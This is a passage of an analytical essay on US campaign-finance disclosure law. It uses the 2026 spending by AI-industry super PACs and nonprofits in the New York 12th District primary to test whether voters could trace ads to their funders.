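The strongest objection to wider disclosure is that it can hurt donors. In 1956, Alabama's attorney general demanded the names and addresses of the state's members of the NAACP, the civil rights organisation. The NAACP refused, and the state's courts held it in contempt. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court ruled for the organisation because forcing a group to reveal its supporters can stop people from joining it. EPIC's *Donor Privacy* quotes the Court's statement that members had already faced "economic reprisal, loss of employment, threat of physical coercion". Primo's review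 notes that the NAACP's membership in the southern states fell from 128,716 to 79,677 between 1955 and 1957, and attributes part of the fall to such demands. Members also faced severe violence and economic pressure in those years, so the figures cannot show how much of the fall the demands caused.

The Supreme Court has addressed election money in a separate line of cases. *Buckley* upheld donor reporting for campaigns, and *Citizens United* upheld disclosure for electioneering communications. *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) raised the question whether the privacy cases would override those rulings.

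California had required charities to give the state a confidential list of their major donors. Two charities sued, and the Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. The majority held that a donor disclosure rule must be *narrowly tailored*, meaning it must not collect far more than its purpose needs. California's rule covered some 60,000 nonprofits, but the state had used donor information in only five of about 540 investigations over ten years, according to Smith. The state had also let nearly 1,800 of the confidential forms become public. Chief Justice John Roberts noted that hundreds of charities across the political spectrum had voiced concern, according to the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University.

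*Bonta* did not decide anything about election ads. Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the charity that won the case, accepts that the ruling did not address disclaimers in its brief with Upper Midwest Law Center, *Brief for Amici Curiae Upper Midwest Law Center* (2026). Smith expected the reporting of large gifts to PACs to survive, so *Bonta* leaves the core of the reports on Leading the Future in place. He thought the ruling weakened the legal basis for other measures, including rules that would make a nonprofit name all its donors after a small amount of election spending, or extend disclosure to ads that mention a candidate more than 60 days before a vote.

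Lower courts have mostly upheld election disclosure laws since then. The First Circuit upheld a Rhode Island law in 2021, the Ninth Circuit left San Francisco's top-donor disclaimer in place in 2023, and the Tenth Circuit rejected a challenge to New Mexico's donor rules in a 2025 opinion by Judge Federico. The Supreme Court has remained protective of donors outside elections. In April 2026, it ruled unanimously that New Jersey had burdened an anti-abortion charity's freedom of association simply by subpoenaing its donor information, as Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*.

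The 2026 brief urging the Court to hear a challenge to an Alaska law argues that disclosure can tie donors to ads they never saw or agreed with. This applies directly to the AI networks. If someone gave to Public First Action because they wanted legal protection for AI whistleblowers, putting their name on an ad for or against immigration raids would misinform viewers about the donor. Even naming Anthropic could mislead viewers if the company's ban on using its gifts for elections was obeyed. This is a serious objection to naming a nonprofit's donors indiscriminately, but it has little force against naming a super PAC's donors, who know they are paying for election ads.

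Fear of reprisals also varies with the donor. In his Cato essay *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta*, Smith recalls that in 2008 a group called Accountable America used disclosure reports to send warning letters to nearly 10,000 conservative donors, hoping to discourage contributions. An AI engineer who gives $500 to a super PAC that her employer's president opposes has a similar reason to worry, because the FEC publishes her name and her employer. A venture capital firm that gives millions can withstand criticism far more easily.

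### Does disclosure stop people from giving?

The evidence on deterrence comes mostly from ordinary donors. Primo's review cites a survey by Dick Carpenter in which almost 60 percent of respondents said they would think twice about giving to a ballot-measure campaign if it meant disclosing their personal information. It also cites a field experiment by Ricardo Perez-Truglia and Guillermo Cruces, who gave people information about their neighbours' political donations. People whose politics differed from their neighbours' then gave less often. The experiment is stronger evidence than the survey because it measured what people did. Primo concedes that researchers have published almost nothing on the paperwork costs.

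*Disclosing Disclosure* reports an attempt to measure deterrence in real campaigns. Carpenter, Primo and two colleagues asked 1,063 candidates in the 2012 general elections for Congress to post a notice on their campaigns' donation pages for two weeks in September. The notice would tell donors that their name, address, occupation and employer, and the amount of any gift of $200 or more, would be publicly available in searchable online databases. Campaigns already had to mention that the law required them to collect and report such details, but not that the public could search them. The researchers planned to compare donations to campaigns that did and did not post the notice, allowing for factors such as how competitive the race was.

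The researchers called off the comparison because only 78 candidates replied and 21 agreed. They argue that the refusals are themselves evidence, because campaigns would not mind telling donors about disclosure if it did no harm. One candidate replied, "It sounds like you are asking me to cut my own throat here". The candidates who agreed had little to lose. They won 13 percent of the vote on average, and only one was an incumbent.

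The paper shows that some campaigns expected the notice to scare donors away. It doesn't show how many, because 985 candidates never answered and might simply have ignored an unsolicited request. Of those who gave a reason, about a quarter, or at most 20 campaigns, mentioned a chilling effect. A similar share cited a lack of time or staff, and nearly a third said they took no contributions at all. A cautious campaign might also refuse to change its donation page seven weeks before an election if it saw even a slight chance of losing money, regardless of how donors would actually have reacted. If the study had gone ahead, the campaigns posting the notice would have been volunteers, mostly long shots, and hard to compare with the rest.

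Carpenter's connections matter here, as Primo's do. The paper lists only his post at the University of Colorado, but *Politics for Professionals Only*, an earlier article he wrote with Milyo and Ross, also lists him as director of strategic research at the Institute for Justice.

The surveys and the abandoned experiment offer little evidence about the people who paid for the AI ads. The notice would have told small donors about a rule that many of them did not know, but people who give millions to a super PAC, as Leading the Future's main donors did, almost certainly know that the FEC will publish the gift. Other potential donors may have given nothing, or given to a nonprofit, to keep their names private, and the public record cannot show how many did.

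## The view that the rules fail, and two explanations of why

Viewers of ads from Think Big or Jobs and Democracy PAC usually couldn't tell from the ads that AI industry money had paid for them. Critics of the present rules explain this in two ways. Some think voters have a right to know who is speaking to them and disclosure can tell them, but Congress and the FEC have left gaps in the rules. Others think disclosure is the wrong tool, because a donor's name doesn't reveal what the donor wants, and a funder with an unpopular cause can always advertise about something else. Wider and faster reporting should help if the gaps are to blame, but if disclosure is the wrong tool, the remaining choices are to limit the spending or leave it alone.

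### The voter's interest in knowing who is speaking

The legal case for disclosure comes mainly from three Supreme Court decisions. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Court gave three reasons for requiring campaigns to report their donors. The reports help voters judge candidates, partly by showing whose interests a candidate is likely to serve. Publicity deters corruption, because people who know a politician's biggest backers can watch for favours after the election. Regulators also need the records to catch violations of the contribution limits. Voters' need to know where election money comes from is called the *informational interest*.

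*Buckley* also upheld reporting requirements for people who spend independently of any campaign, since donors might otherwise use such spending to avoid disclosure. To keep the requirements from being too vague, the justices limited them to ads that expressly urged the election or defeat of a candidate. Advertisers could easily avoid such wording. An ad could condemn a candidate's record and tell viewers to call her and complain, without revealing who had paid for it.

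Congress closed part of this gap in 2002, when it created the category of electioneering communications. In *McConnell v. Federal Election Commission* (2003), the Supreme Court upheld the new disclosure rules and described how sponsors had previously concealed who they were. "Citizens for Better Medicare" sounded like a grassroots movement but was a platform for drug manufacturers. "Republicans for Clean Air", which ran ads in the 2000 Republican presidential primary, consisted of two brothers, Charles and Sam Wyly, who spent $25 million on ads for the candidate they favoured. Business groups opposed to organised labour funded "The Coalition-Americans Working for Real Change". The Court quoted the trial judges' complaint that such advertisers wanted to speak "while hiding behind dubious and misleading names".

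The Supreme Court's *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) ended limits on companies' independent election spending, but eight of the nine justices upheld the disclaimer and reporting rules. Citizens United, a conservative nonprofit, had made a hostile film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to advertise it shortly before the 2008 primaries. The group argued that its ads only invited people to watch a film, so information about its funders would not help anyone vote. The Court replied that "the public has an interest in knowing who is speaking about a candidate" close to an election, even if the ad is purely commercial. The same reasoning supports disclosure on an off-topic ad, so a sponsor cannot avoid the rules by arguing that its ad is about drug prices.

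The Court also held that the informational interest was enough by itself to justify the reporting rule. Wood explains that because the Court believes independent spending cannot corrupt a candidate, informing voters is now the main reason for making independent spenders disclose anything. *Veiled Political Actors*, a paper on ballot-measure campaigns, similarly treats improving voters' competence as the most persuasive reason for disclosure in those contests.

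All this reasoning relies on the *source cue*, which means using knowledge of who is speaking as a shortcut for judging a message. The majority in *Citizens United* expected disclosure to help voters "give proper weight to different speakers and messages". That works if voters can tell from the speaker's identity what the speaker stands to gain. They probably could with Citizens for Better Medicare. The group lobbied against efforts to add a drug benefit to Medicare, according to SourceWatch's *Citizens for Better Medicare*, a wiki page from an organization critical of corporate lobbying. The group's ads were about the drug makers' own business, so anyone who learned that drug makers had paid for them could see why.

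Another ad the justices discussed in *McConnell* is closer to the 2026 ads. In a 1996 congressional race in Montana, a group called Citizens for Reform accused the candidate Bill Yellowtail of hitting his wife and missing child support payments, then asked viewers to tell him to support family values. The justices did not believe the ad was only about family values. But they needed to show only that it was about an election, so they did not have to ask what its funders wanted from a congressman. Viewers would not have learned that from a disclaimer or a donor report either.

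### Holes in the rules

Critics who accept the Court's reasoning argue that disclosure fails because the current rules don't follow that reasoning. The Campaign Legal Center argues that allowing unlimited corporate spending without disclosing the funders contradicts the Court's own theory in *Citizens United*, which paired unlimited spending with disclosure. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who wrote the majority opinion, expected this to work because prompt online reports would let citizens see which interests supported their representatives. Yet the Brennan Center found that groups with undisclosed donors put at least $1.9 billion into the 2024 federal races, almost twice the previous record, set in 2020.

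The FEC itself created some of the gaps in the disclosure rules. One of its rules requires a group to name only the donors who gave to further its electioneering communications. In *Van Hollen v. Federal Election Commission*, a district judge struck the rule down, calling it an "easily exploited loophole" that let true sponsors hide and citing the misleading names from *McConnell*. The rule survived on appeal in 2016.

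The Campaign Legal Center has applied the same argument to AI money. In *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* (2026), it announced a complaint to the FEC accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. Its September study of the industry recommends stronger transparency rules and better enforcement of the ban on coordinating with candidates.

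Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* mainly criticises the groups that favour regulation, but it also faults Leading the Future. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is one of the biggest spenders on the midterms, but because he and his wife gave in a personal capacity, the company can say it is staying out of the elections.

The missing donor names are a good explanation for part of what happened in 2026. *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs* (Claypool, 2026), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, counts corporate gifts to super PACs using FEC data through March. The count includes $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz to Leading the Future but not the $20 million that Anthropic pledged to the other side, because the pledge did not appear in FEC filings. Someone who read only the filings would have concluded that nearly all the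 corporate AI money came from one side.

But if missing names were the main problem, Leading the Future's ads should have been much easier to see through than Public First's, because Leading the Future is a super PAC and reports its main donors. To someone watching television, its ads were about as opaque as Public First's. The name "Think Big" isn't misleading in the way that "Citizens for Better Medicare" was, because it gives no impression, true or false, of who is behind it. Although the full list of donors was on the FEC's website, the ad about Alex Bores and ICE gave viewers no reason to think of AI.

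### A payer's name without a purpose

Even viewers who know the donors may not be able to work out what the donors want. Andreessen Horowitz invests in both cryptocurrency and AI companies. According to Claypool, it was a top contributor in 2024 to the crypto industry's Fairshake before it gave $50 million to Leading the Future. If an ad listed the firm as a donor, viewers would have to know the firm's recent history to tell which industry the ad was meant to help.

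The Brockmans are a harder case. Claypool found that they gave $25 million to Leading the Future and another $25 million to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. If an American Mission ad praising a Republican's loyalty to Trump had listed them as donors, a viewer who knew about both gifts could reasonably have concluded that two Trump supporters were paying for a pro-Trump message. The donor information would have been accurate and complete, but it would have made the ad look more straightforward than it was.

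Claypool's report is about super PACs that put one industry's interests ahead of either party's. Its three examples are Fairshake, Leading the Future, and Win for America, which is funded by online betting companies. They can support or attack candidates of either party in both primaries and general elections. By the end of March, companies in their own sectors had given them a total of $175 million. This structure takes away another clue for voters. They can usually guess what a party's super PAC wants, but a super PAC that praises a "MAGA warrior" in Texas and a critic of Trump in Utah has no consistent party line.

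Neither the ad nor the donor report stated the ad's purpose, but these groups are open about their aims elsewhere. Leading the Future's website, which Claypool quotes, gives its aim as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". Anyone who traced Think Big to Leading the Future, its parent group, and found that page would have understood the purpose.

Ryan Cooper, a writer for The American Prospect, sees the choice of subject as deliberate. In a passage that Common Dreams quotes, he argues that PACs for unpopular industries avoid the issues they care about and run "pretextual ads" on other subjects. His examples are the crypto industry's campaign against Senator Sherrod Brown and pro-Israel groups' campaigns against Representatives Jamaal Bowman, Cori Bush and Thomas Massie. AI's backers have a similar reason to change the subject. A Heatmap News poll found that Americans opposed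 data centres by 71 percent to 21, a swing of 49 points in a year.

Cooper also predicts that anything Leading the Future produces "will almost certainly be dishonest", which goes too far. Melissa Bean did vote for the Affordable Care Act. But the ads left out why the funder cared about the race, and they could mislead a viewer about that even if every sentence in them was true.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

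*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2010), by the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar of the University of Chicago and Carl Schneider of the University of Michigan, makes a much broader argument. It concludes that laws requiring one party to give another a standard set of facts, such as the interest rate on a loan or the risks of an operation, generally fail. Ben-Shahar and Schneider found several hundred of these laws in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, then reviewed research on whether such laws work.

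Their main explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts and describe them clearly. The party with the information must collect it and pass it on as intended. The person receiving it must notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. Each stage is difficult, so few disclosures succeed at all of them. The four steps between an off-topic ad and a voter's decision depend on each other in the same way.

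*More Than You Wanted to Know* (Ben-Shahar, 2014), a summary of the professors' book, adds the "accumulation problem", which is that even a clear disclosure has to compete with all the others a person receives. When a federal agency redesigned its mortgage forms, the new ones scored well in laboratory tests, but a real borrower still got at least 50 forms, often more than 100 pages in all. Voters in New York's 12th District had a similar problem, because each ad with a disclaimer gave them one more unfamiliar name. They could easily have missed a disclaimer that people notice in an experiment.

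Voters also have less reason than borrowers to make the effort, because misreading a mortgage can cost a borrower thousands of dollars, while misjudging an ad affects only one vote among many.

But Ben-Shahar and Schneider mention campaign finance only in passing, and their evidence comes from other fields. Their argument fits disclaimers better than donor reports. Like the disclosures they criticise, a disclaimer is a fixed message that every viewer gets at a moment the law has chosen. Donor reports can reach voters through the journalists and opponents who read them.

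Ben-Shahar's answer to this is that experts who digest information for the public do not need mandated disclosure. That may be true of mortgages, where an adviser can compare the terms lenders offer, but without the law outsiders could not get the names of super PAC donors unless someone volunteered or leaked them. Demand Progress, a progressive advocacy group, used FEC filings to build AI Money Watch, a website that covered Leading the Future's spending in 21 races when Common Dreams reported on the site. Public First Action does not have to file the same reports, and the public knows that Anthropic gave it money largely because Anthropic announced it.

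The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure* describes another scholar's view that Ben-Shahar and Schneider overreach in their broader argument and ignore many situations where mandatory disclosure seems to work.

The professors' point about side effects may matter more for election law. They argue that mandated disclosure can drive out better regulation, because lawmakers who have required disclosure feel they have dealt with the problem. Similarly, the majority in *Citizens United* described disclosure as a less restrictive alternative to broader limits on speech, so disclosure became part of the case for removing the limits. That case is weaker if disclosure does not inform voters.

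### When disclosure would change a funder's choice

A small example with invented numbers can test the claim that funders will simply choose another subject. Suppose a funder can afford one ad in a close race and wants its candidate to win.

An off-topic ad, such as one about border security, gains the candidate 10 net votes for every 1,000 viewers who don't know who paid for it. An ad about the funder's own issue gains only 2, either because the cause is unpopular or because few voters care about it. Viewers can tell the funder's interest from that ad's subject, so disclosure doesn't change how many votes it gains. Let *s* be the share of viewers who learn who paid for the off-topic ad, and let *r* be the net votes it gains per 1,000 of those viewers.

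The off-topic ad then gains 10 × (1 − *s*) + *r* × *s* votes per 1,000 viewers. The funder does better with an ad about its own issue once this falls below 2, which happens when *s* is greater than (10 − 2) ÷ (10 − *r*). If the off-topic ad stops working on people who know who paid, *r* is 0 and more than 80 percent of viewers have to find out before the funder does better by switching. If those people turn against the candidate and *r* is −10, the threshold is 40 percent. If they mostly don't mind and *r* is 6, the off-topic ad gains more votes than the ad about the funder's own issue even when every viewer knows who paid.

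The table also covers a funder whose own issue works nearly as well as an ad subject, gaining 9 votes per 1,000 viewers. Each percentage is the share of viewers who must learn who paid for the ad before the funder switches subjects.

| Effect on viewers who learn who paid | Own-issue ad gains 2 | Own-issue ad gains 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Ad loses some force (*r* = 6) | never switches | 25% |
| Ad stops working (*r* = 0) | 80% | 10% |
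| Viewers turn against the candidate (*r* = −10) | 40% | 5% |

Both AI networks probably belong in the middle column. Leading the Future's cause is unpopular, and Brad Carson of Public First has said that AI isn't the first thing on voters' minds. If only one viewer in sixteen learns who paid, as in the earlier illustration of the four steps, neither network has a reason to switch its ads to AI, and raising that share to a third would not change this. The sceptics are right that disclosure is unlikely to push such funders into advertising about AI. Disclosure works best on funders with a strong issue of their own, who have the least to hide.

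The example also shows two weaknesses in the sceptics' argument. They treat the funder's unpopularity only as a reason to avoid its own issue, but it may also make viewers angrier when they find out who paid. That would move an unpopular funder down the table, where a smaller share is enough. Disclosure can also work without changing the ad's subject. If 30 percent of viewers know who paid and the ad stops working on them, it gains 7 votes per 1,000 instead of 10. The ad is still about border security, but those viewers have judged it knowing who paid, which is what the Supreme Court said disclosure was for.

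Sometimes disclosure would lead the funder to run no ad at all. If an ad about its own issue would lose votes, the funder would never run one, however much viewers knew. It would also drop the off-topic ad once enough viewers knew who funded it for that ad to lose votes. When *r* is −10, that takes more than half of viewers. The funder could then put the money into lobbying or another race.

### The case for limiting the money

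Some critics conclude that the amount of spending is the real problem. The Campaign Legal Center holds this view and also wants the loopholes closed. In 2024, it called stronger disclosure, along with a more effective FEC, the main way to reduce the harm done by *Citizens United*. In its 2026 study of AI money, it still asks for better disclosure but writes that truly solving the problem means overturning the legal framework that lets companies and billionaires spend without limit. The two positions are compatible, since the earlier one was about what to do while the ruling stands. Claypool also supports a disclosure bill but ultimately wants a constitutional amendment to overturn *Citizens United*.

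By the end of March, corporations had given $517 million to super PACs and similar committees for the 2026 elections, according to Claypool. That was already more than the $461 million they gave in the whole 2024 cycle and almost three times the total for the 2022 midterms. Crypto, technology, AI and online betting companies gave 57 percent of the $517 million.

Justice John Paul Stevens made the main argument for limits in his partial dissent in *Citizens United*. He thought that corruption includes more than trading votes for money. A company that can pay for a wave of attack ads can influence a politician by threatening to run them, and telling voters who would be paying does nothing to weaken that threat. Candidates tend to know who is paying even without disclosure. The justices in *McConnell* found that candidates and officeholders often knew who was behind the issue ads of the 1990s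 when the public did not.

Stevens also worried that heavy corporate spending could make a company's views look more popular than they are. This worry applies much less to off-topic ads, since an ad about deportations does not make people think light regulation of AI is popular.

The majority answered that influence over officials, or access to them, is not corruption, and that the appearance of influence would not make voters lose faith in democracy. It also held that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is a corporation, partly because the same logic would let Congress silence newspapers. The Center for American Progress' *Undoing Citizens United and Reining In Super PACs* cites a Pew survey in which 80 percent of American adults thought campaign donors had too much influence over decisions in Congress. That casts some doubt on the majority's prediction about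 faith in democracy, but without comparable figures from before 2010, it doesn't show how much of the distrust the ruling caused.

Limits have one clear advantage over disclosure for off-topic ads because they work even if no viewer notices anything. But they would not make the remaining ads more open. In the numerical example, a funder who can reach only half as many people still gains 10 votes per 1,000 viewers from the off-topic ad and 2 from the other. A limit would also cut spending on ads that discuss AI. Forcing funders to advertise on their own subject would be even harder to defend, because officials would have to decide what each funder really cared about.

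Overturning *Citizens United* would not let Congress limit all the AI money either. Congress could restrict what Anthropic or Andreessen Horowitz spends on elections, but *Buckley* struck down limits on individuals' independent spending in 1976, and that part of the ruling would stand unless an amendment covered it too. Even if Congress could again limit gifts to super PACs, Greg Brockman could still buy ads directly. The disclaimer would then have to name him as responsible for the content, and viewers who knew who he was would learn more from that than from "Think Big."

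## Whether a voter can trace an ad to its payer before voting

Unlike a limit on election spending, disclosure helps only if somebody can find out who paid for an ad before the vote. The New York primary of June 23, 2026, is a good test because both AI networks advertised there about the same candidate. Think Big attacked Alex Bores over Palantir's contract with ICE, and Jobs and Democracy PAC defended him. Each disclaimer gave viewers one name to start tracing the payer from.

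### From Think Big to its donors

Think Big registered with the FEC on October 15, 2025, two months after its parent, Leading the Future. It began attacking Bores late that year but didn't file its first list of donors until January 30, 2026, at about the time the ad about ICE went on air. The dates are in Campaign Legal Center's *Complaint* (2026), which asks the FEC to investigate the network's spending and cites the records it relies on.

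Almost all of Think Big's money came from two donors. By mid-October, Leading the Future had given it $24.5 million and Ron Conway, a Silicon Valley venture capitalist, had given $500,000, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). Leading the Future is a *pass-through*, an organisation that passes donors' money to the group buying the ad, so that the group's reports list the organisation instead of the original donors. But as a super PAC, it also files its own reports. By the end of April, these listed Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm, Greg and Anna Brockman, and the AI company Perplexity as donors. A voter could therefore trace the ad to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, in two searches, almost two months before the primary.

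The filings are still easy to misread. Campaign Legal Center lists $25 million from Andreessen, $25 million from Horowitz and another $50 million from the firm. The Tech Oversight Project, which studied the April reports, thought the latest gifts looked like a partner donation from the firm. If a filing lists such a gift under both the firm's name and each partner's, the $50 million has been counted twice, and the donors gave $75 million in total, not $125 million. Double counting would explain why published totals for the network differ so much.

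The reports on the ads themselves are less informative. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on February 14, lists $124,722 for digital advertising against Bores and a total so far of $1.2 million. It names the company that received the money, but the form has no space for an ad's title or subject. A voter could confirm that Think Big was spending against Bores that week, but couldn't tell which ad the money bought or whether any of the ads concerned immigration.

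The quickest way to discover the AI interest was through Think Big's website, not FEC records. The site's address ends in ".ai", and in late April the site described the group's mission as backing Democrats with a "pro-innovation, pro-AI vision". A payer can give its website as the contact detail in a disclaimer, so some viewers may have seen the address on screen. Anyone could probably have found the site by searching for the group's name.

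Think Big filed monthly in 2026, so it did not have to name June's donors until after the primary. The delay made little difference in this race, because Leading the Future was the main donor throughout.

### From Jobs and Democracy PAC to Public First Action

A voter who looked up the PAC defending Bores could not trace the money as far. By the end of September, Jobs and Democracy PAC had raised $20.7 million, of which $15.4 million, about three-quarters, came from the nonprofit Public First Action, according to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* (2026). That page lists the nonprofit twice, with and without "Inc" after its name, so a reader has to add the two entries. The FEC's records don't show who funded the nonprofit, because it files no donor list.

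Some of the smaller gifts can be traced to people in the AI industry. Jan Leike, whose listed employer is Anthropic, gave $100,000, and Todor Markov, of Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave $50,000. These gifts don't show what either donor's employer wanted, just as the Brockmans' gifts don't show that OpenAI supports Leading the Future.

The public knows about the nonprofit's main donor because the donor chose to announce its gifts. Anthropic (2026) announced its first $20 million on February 12. A week later, Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reported that Public First Action's Democratic arm was spending $450,000 to help Bores. A voter who saw that article knew four months before the primary that an AI company had funded the group behind the ads.

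Whether Anthropic's money paid for the ads is a separate question. The February announcement said the gift would support public education about AI and promote safeguards, and it did not mention any ban on election use. On July 21, four weeks after the primary, Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million gift and wrote that Public First Action may not use either gift to sway an election at any level of government.

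The ban does not cover the $1 million that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, personally gave to Public First PAC. The PAC can spend the money on elections and, as Koltai found, has passed $4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC. Both committees have to name their donors, but a voter in June could not have known about Amodei's gift. He made it in May, and it became public only in filings released on July 15, 22 days after the primary, according to Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026).

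Anthropic says its money did not pay for election ads, and the fundraising totals make that plausible. *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026) reports that the group announced on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, and cites a person familiar with the matter who said Anthropic had not added to its first $20 million. Even if the total includes gifts made directly to the network's super PACs, other donors had given far more than the $24.3 million that the nonprofit passed on to those committees. If Anthropic is right, voters may have been looking at the wrong donor. Anthropic was the only large donor to the nonprofit they could name, and the public does not know whose money paid for the ads.

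The table shows when each fact about the two sets of ads came out.

| Date | What became public | Source |
|---|---|---|
| October 15, 2025 | Think Big registers as a super PAC | FEC |
| January 30, 2026 | Think Big's first donor report | FEC |
| February 12 | Anthropic's first $20M to Public First Action | Company announcement |
| February 14 | Think Big's spending against Bores reaches $1.2M | FEC |
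| February 19 | Public First Action's Democratic arm is spending $450,000 for Bores | Press |
| June 11 (due date) | Jobs and Democracy PAC's donors up to June 3 | FEC |
| June 20 (due date) | Think Big's donors up to May 31 | FEC |
| **June 23** | **New York primary** | |
| July 15 | Amodei's $1M gift, made in May | FEC |
| July 21 | Anthropic's second $20M, and its statement that both gifts are barred from election use | Company announcement |

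Jobs and Democracy PAC filed quarterly, so it owed a pre-primary report that Think Big did not. It had spent $3.9 million on Bores by June 9, according to its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026). The two networks together spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Bores, according to Sledge, and Think Big spent about $8.2 million of that. The Public First network therefore spent about $13 million, most of it in the last two weeks or through its other committees.

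### When passing money on is illegal

A nonprofit may legally give some of its money to a super PAC, but federal law bans *straw donors*, people or organisations that contribute somebody else's money as their own. A committee has to report the true source of a contribution even if the money came through an intermediary. If a nonprofit raises money for its general work and later decides to give some of it to a super PAC, the nonprofit is the donor. If a supporter gives the nonprofit money to pass on to a super PAC, the supporter is the donor, and the super PAC should name the supporter in its report.

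Intentions are hard to prove, so complaints tend to rely on timing. On November 30, 2026, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW) announced a complaint about the Alaska Senate race. *FEC should investigate Alaska nonprofit and super PAC's apparent straw donor scheme* describes a nonprofit, Alaska Headwaters, that gave $1.4 million to Forward Alaska, a super PAC backing the Democratic candidate, Mary Peltola. The nonprofit made the gift ten days after it was incorporated and, by its own account, 18 days before it formally launched. Over six weeks it gave another $777,915, partly in the form of consulting. CREW found no activity that could explain how the nonprofit had raised so much so quickly, and nobody has established where the money came from.

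Campaign Legal Center made a similar allegation in August about a race in Colorado. According to its *CLC Alleges Straw Donor Secretly Funded Pop-up Super PAC Targeting Colorado* (2026), a company called U.S. Accountability Project gave $470,000 to a super PAC that spent $485,000 supporting a candidate in a Democratic House primary. Neither watchdog alleges a link to the AI industry in these cases.

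Public First Action differs from Alaska Headwaters in ways that matter legally. It has publicly known leaders and policy goals, and it had been operating for months before the New York primary. Anthropic's condition on its gifts is the opposite of an instruction to pass the money to a super PAC, but outsiders don't know what the unnamed donors asked for. The legal distinction helps voters little, because the super PAC's report lists only an organisation's name, whether the organisation gave its own money or someone else's.

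### Super PACs that appear just before the vote

A *pop-up super PAC* is one formed or funded so close to an election that it does not have to report its donors until after the vote. In *“Pop-up” Super PACs Game the System to Leave Voters in the Dark*, published on December 2, Campaign Legal Center counted 65 of them in the 2026 elections. They spent about $80 million on at least 62 races in at least 26 states, roughly as much as the AI super PACs spent on House and Senate seats.

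Under the monthly schedule, a committee that gets its first money in May has no donors to report until June 20, because the report due on May 20 covers only April. For example, Lead Left, a super PAC with no known connection to AI, registered on April 24, 2026, and began advertising in May for left-wing candidates in Democratic primaries in Texas and Pennsylvania. It filed its report on June 20, after the primaries. All its money had come from Conservative Americans PAC, a group aligned with the Republicans. Campaign Legal Center believes the funders wanted Democrats to nominate candidates who could not win in November.

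Lead Left spent more than $3.1 million in this way, and Campaign Legal Center accepts that the timing is legal. Some groups miss the deadline. Kentucky 4th PAC, which also has no known AI connection, spent nearly $6.7 million on ads attacking Ed Gallrein, who was challenging Representative Thomas Massie in a Republican primary. It filed a required pre-primary report only after Campaign Legal Center complained, weeks after the vote.

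Think Big and Jobs and Democracy PAC were not pop-up super PACs in New York, since both had their main donors on record before the primary. But an established super PAC can also avoid disclosing a new donor until after the vote, by taking the money after the last reporting cut-off before it.

### Payments through new companies

In May 2026, a Campaign Legal Center complaint about Think Big and American Mission accused the Leading the Future network of hiding where its money went, rather than where it came from. Think Big had paid $6.5 million, 96.8 percent of its spending, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC, the company listed in the February report on the Bores ads. American Mission had paid about $4.1 million, 94.4 percent of its spending, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC.

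Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and both used mail centres in Nevada as their addresses. Neither had a website, and Campaign Legal Center found no clients outside the Leading the Future network. Yet Think Big reported paying Lantern for research, polling, television and print advertising, direct mail, text messages, several kinds of consulting, and payment processing. Campaign Legal Center concluded that other firms must have done the work and that the two companies existed to keep those firms' names out of the reports. According to The Tech Oversight Project, Leading the Future also pays its own communications and strategy consultants through a company, Prusik Partners LLC.

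Whether this broke the law depends on a rule about subcontractors. A committee must report everyone it pays more than $200 in a calendar year, with the date, amount and purpose. In 1983, the FEC told Walter Mondale's presidential campaign that it did not have to list the firms its media company hired. The FEC relied on the facts that the company was separate from the campaign, had negotiated its contract at arm's length, and expected to have other clients.

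The FEC has since refused to extend this treatment to companies that were only a cover. Woody Jenkins, a Senate candidate in 1996, paid a phone-bank firm through his campaign's media company because the firm had ties to the white supremacist David Duke. Jenkins admitted he did this to keep the firm's name out of the campaign's reports, and the FEC treated it as a knowing violation. Campaign Legal Center argues that Lantern and Summit Ridge fail all three of the 1983 tests.

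*AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that American Mission and Think Big deny wrongdoing and say they followed the law. Their defense might succeed, because three FEC commissioners voted in 2022 to dismiss a similar complaint about another committee, MAGA PAC. They held that a committee must name a subcontractor only if the company it pays directly is a mere conduit. Under that reading, Think Big could have complied if Lantern did some real work, such as choosing and managing the firms that made the ads. Campaign Legal Center called the reading legally flawed, and the dismissal was still before the courts in May. The evidence against the two new companies is also circumstantial, since public records don't show whether they have staff.

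Think Big kept paying for ads through Lantern after the complaint. Its *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026) of June 10 lists ads in New York and Utah, all paid for through Lantern, and puts the spending against Bores at $6.47 million. Lantern was still receiving payments in late August, when Think Big reported further independent expenditures on a Massachusetts House race. By October 14, Think Big had spent $23.1 million in total, more than three times the amount in the complaint.

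This part of the trail matters less than the others to a voter looking for the AI interest behind an ad, because the missing names are those of pollsters, producers and media buyers, and the donors' names were public all along. The consultants' names help reporters and regulators check whether a super PAC is coordinating with a candidate, for instance by hiring the same firm. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that the network's consultants may have wanted to avoid bad publicity, or pressure from politicians who expect them to work for only one party.

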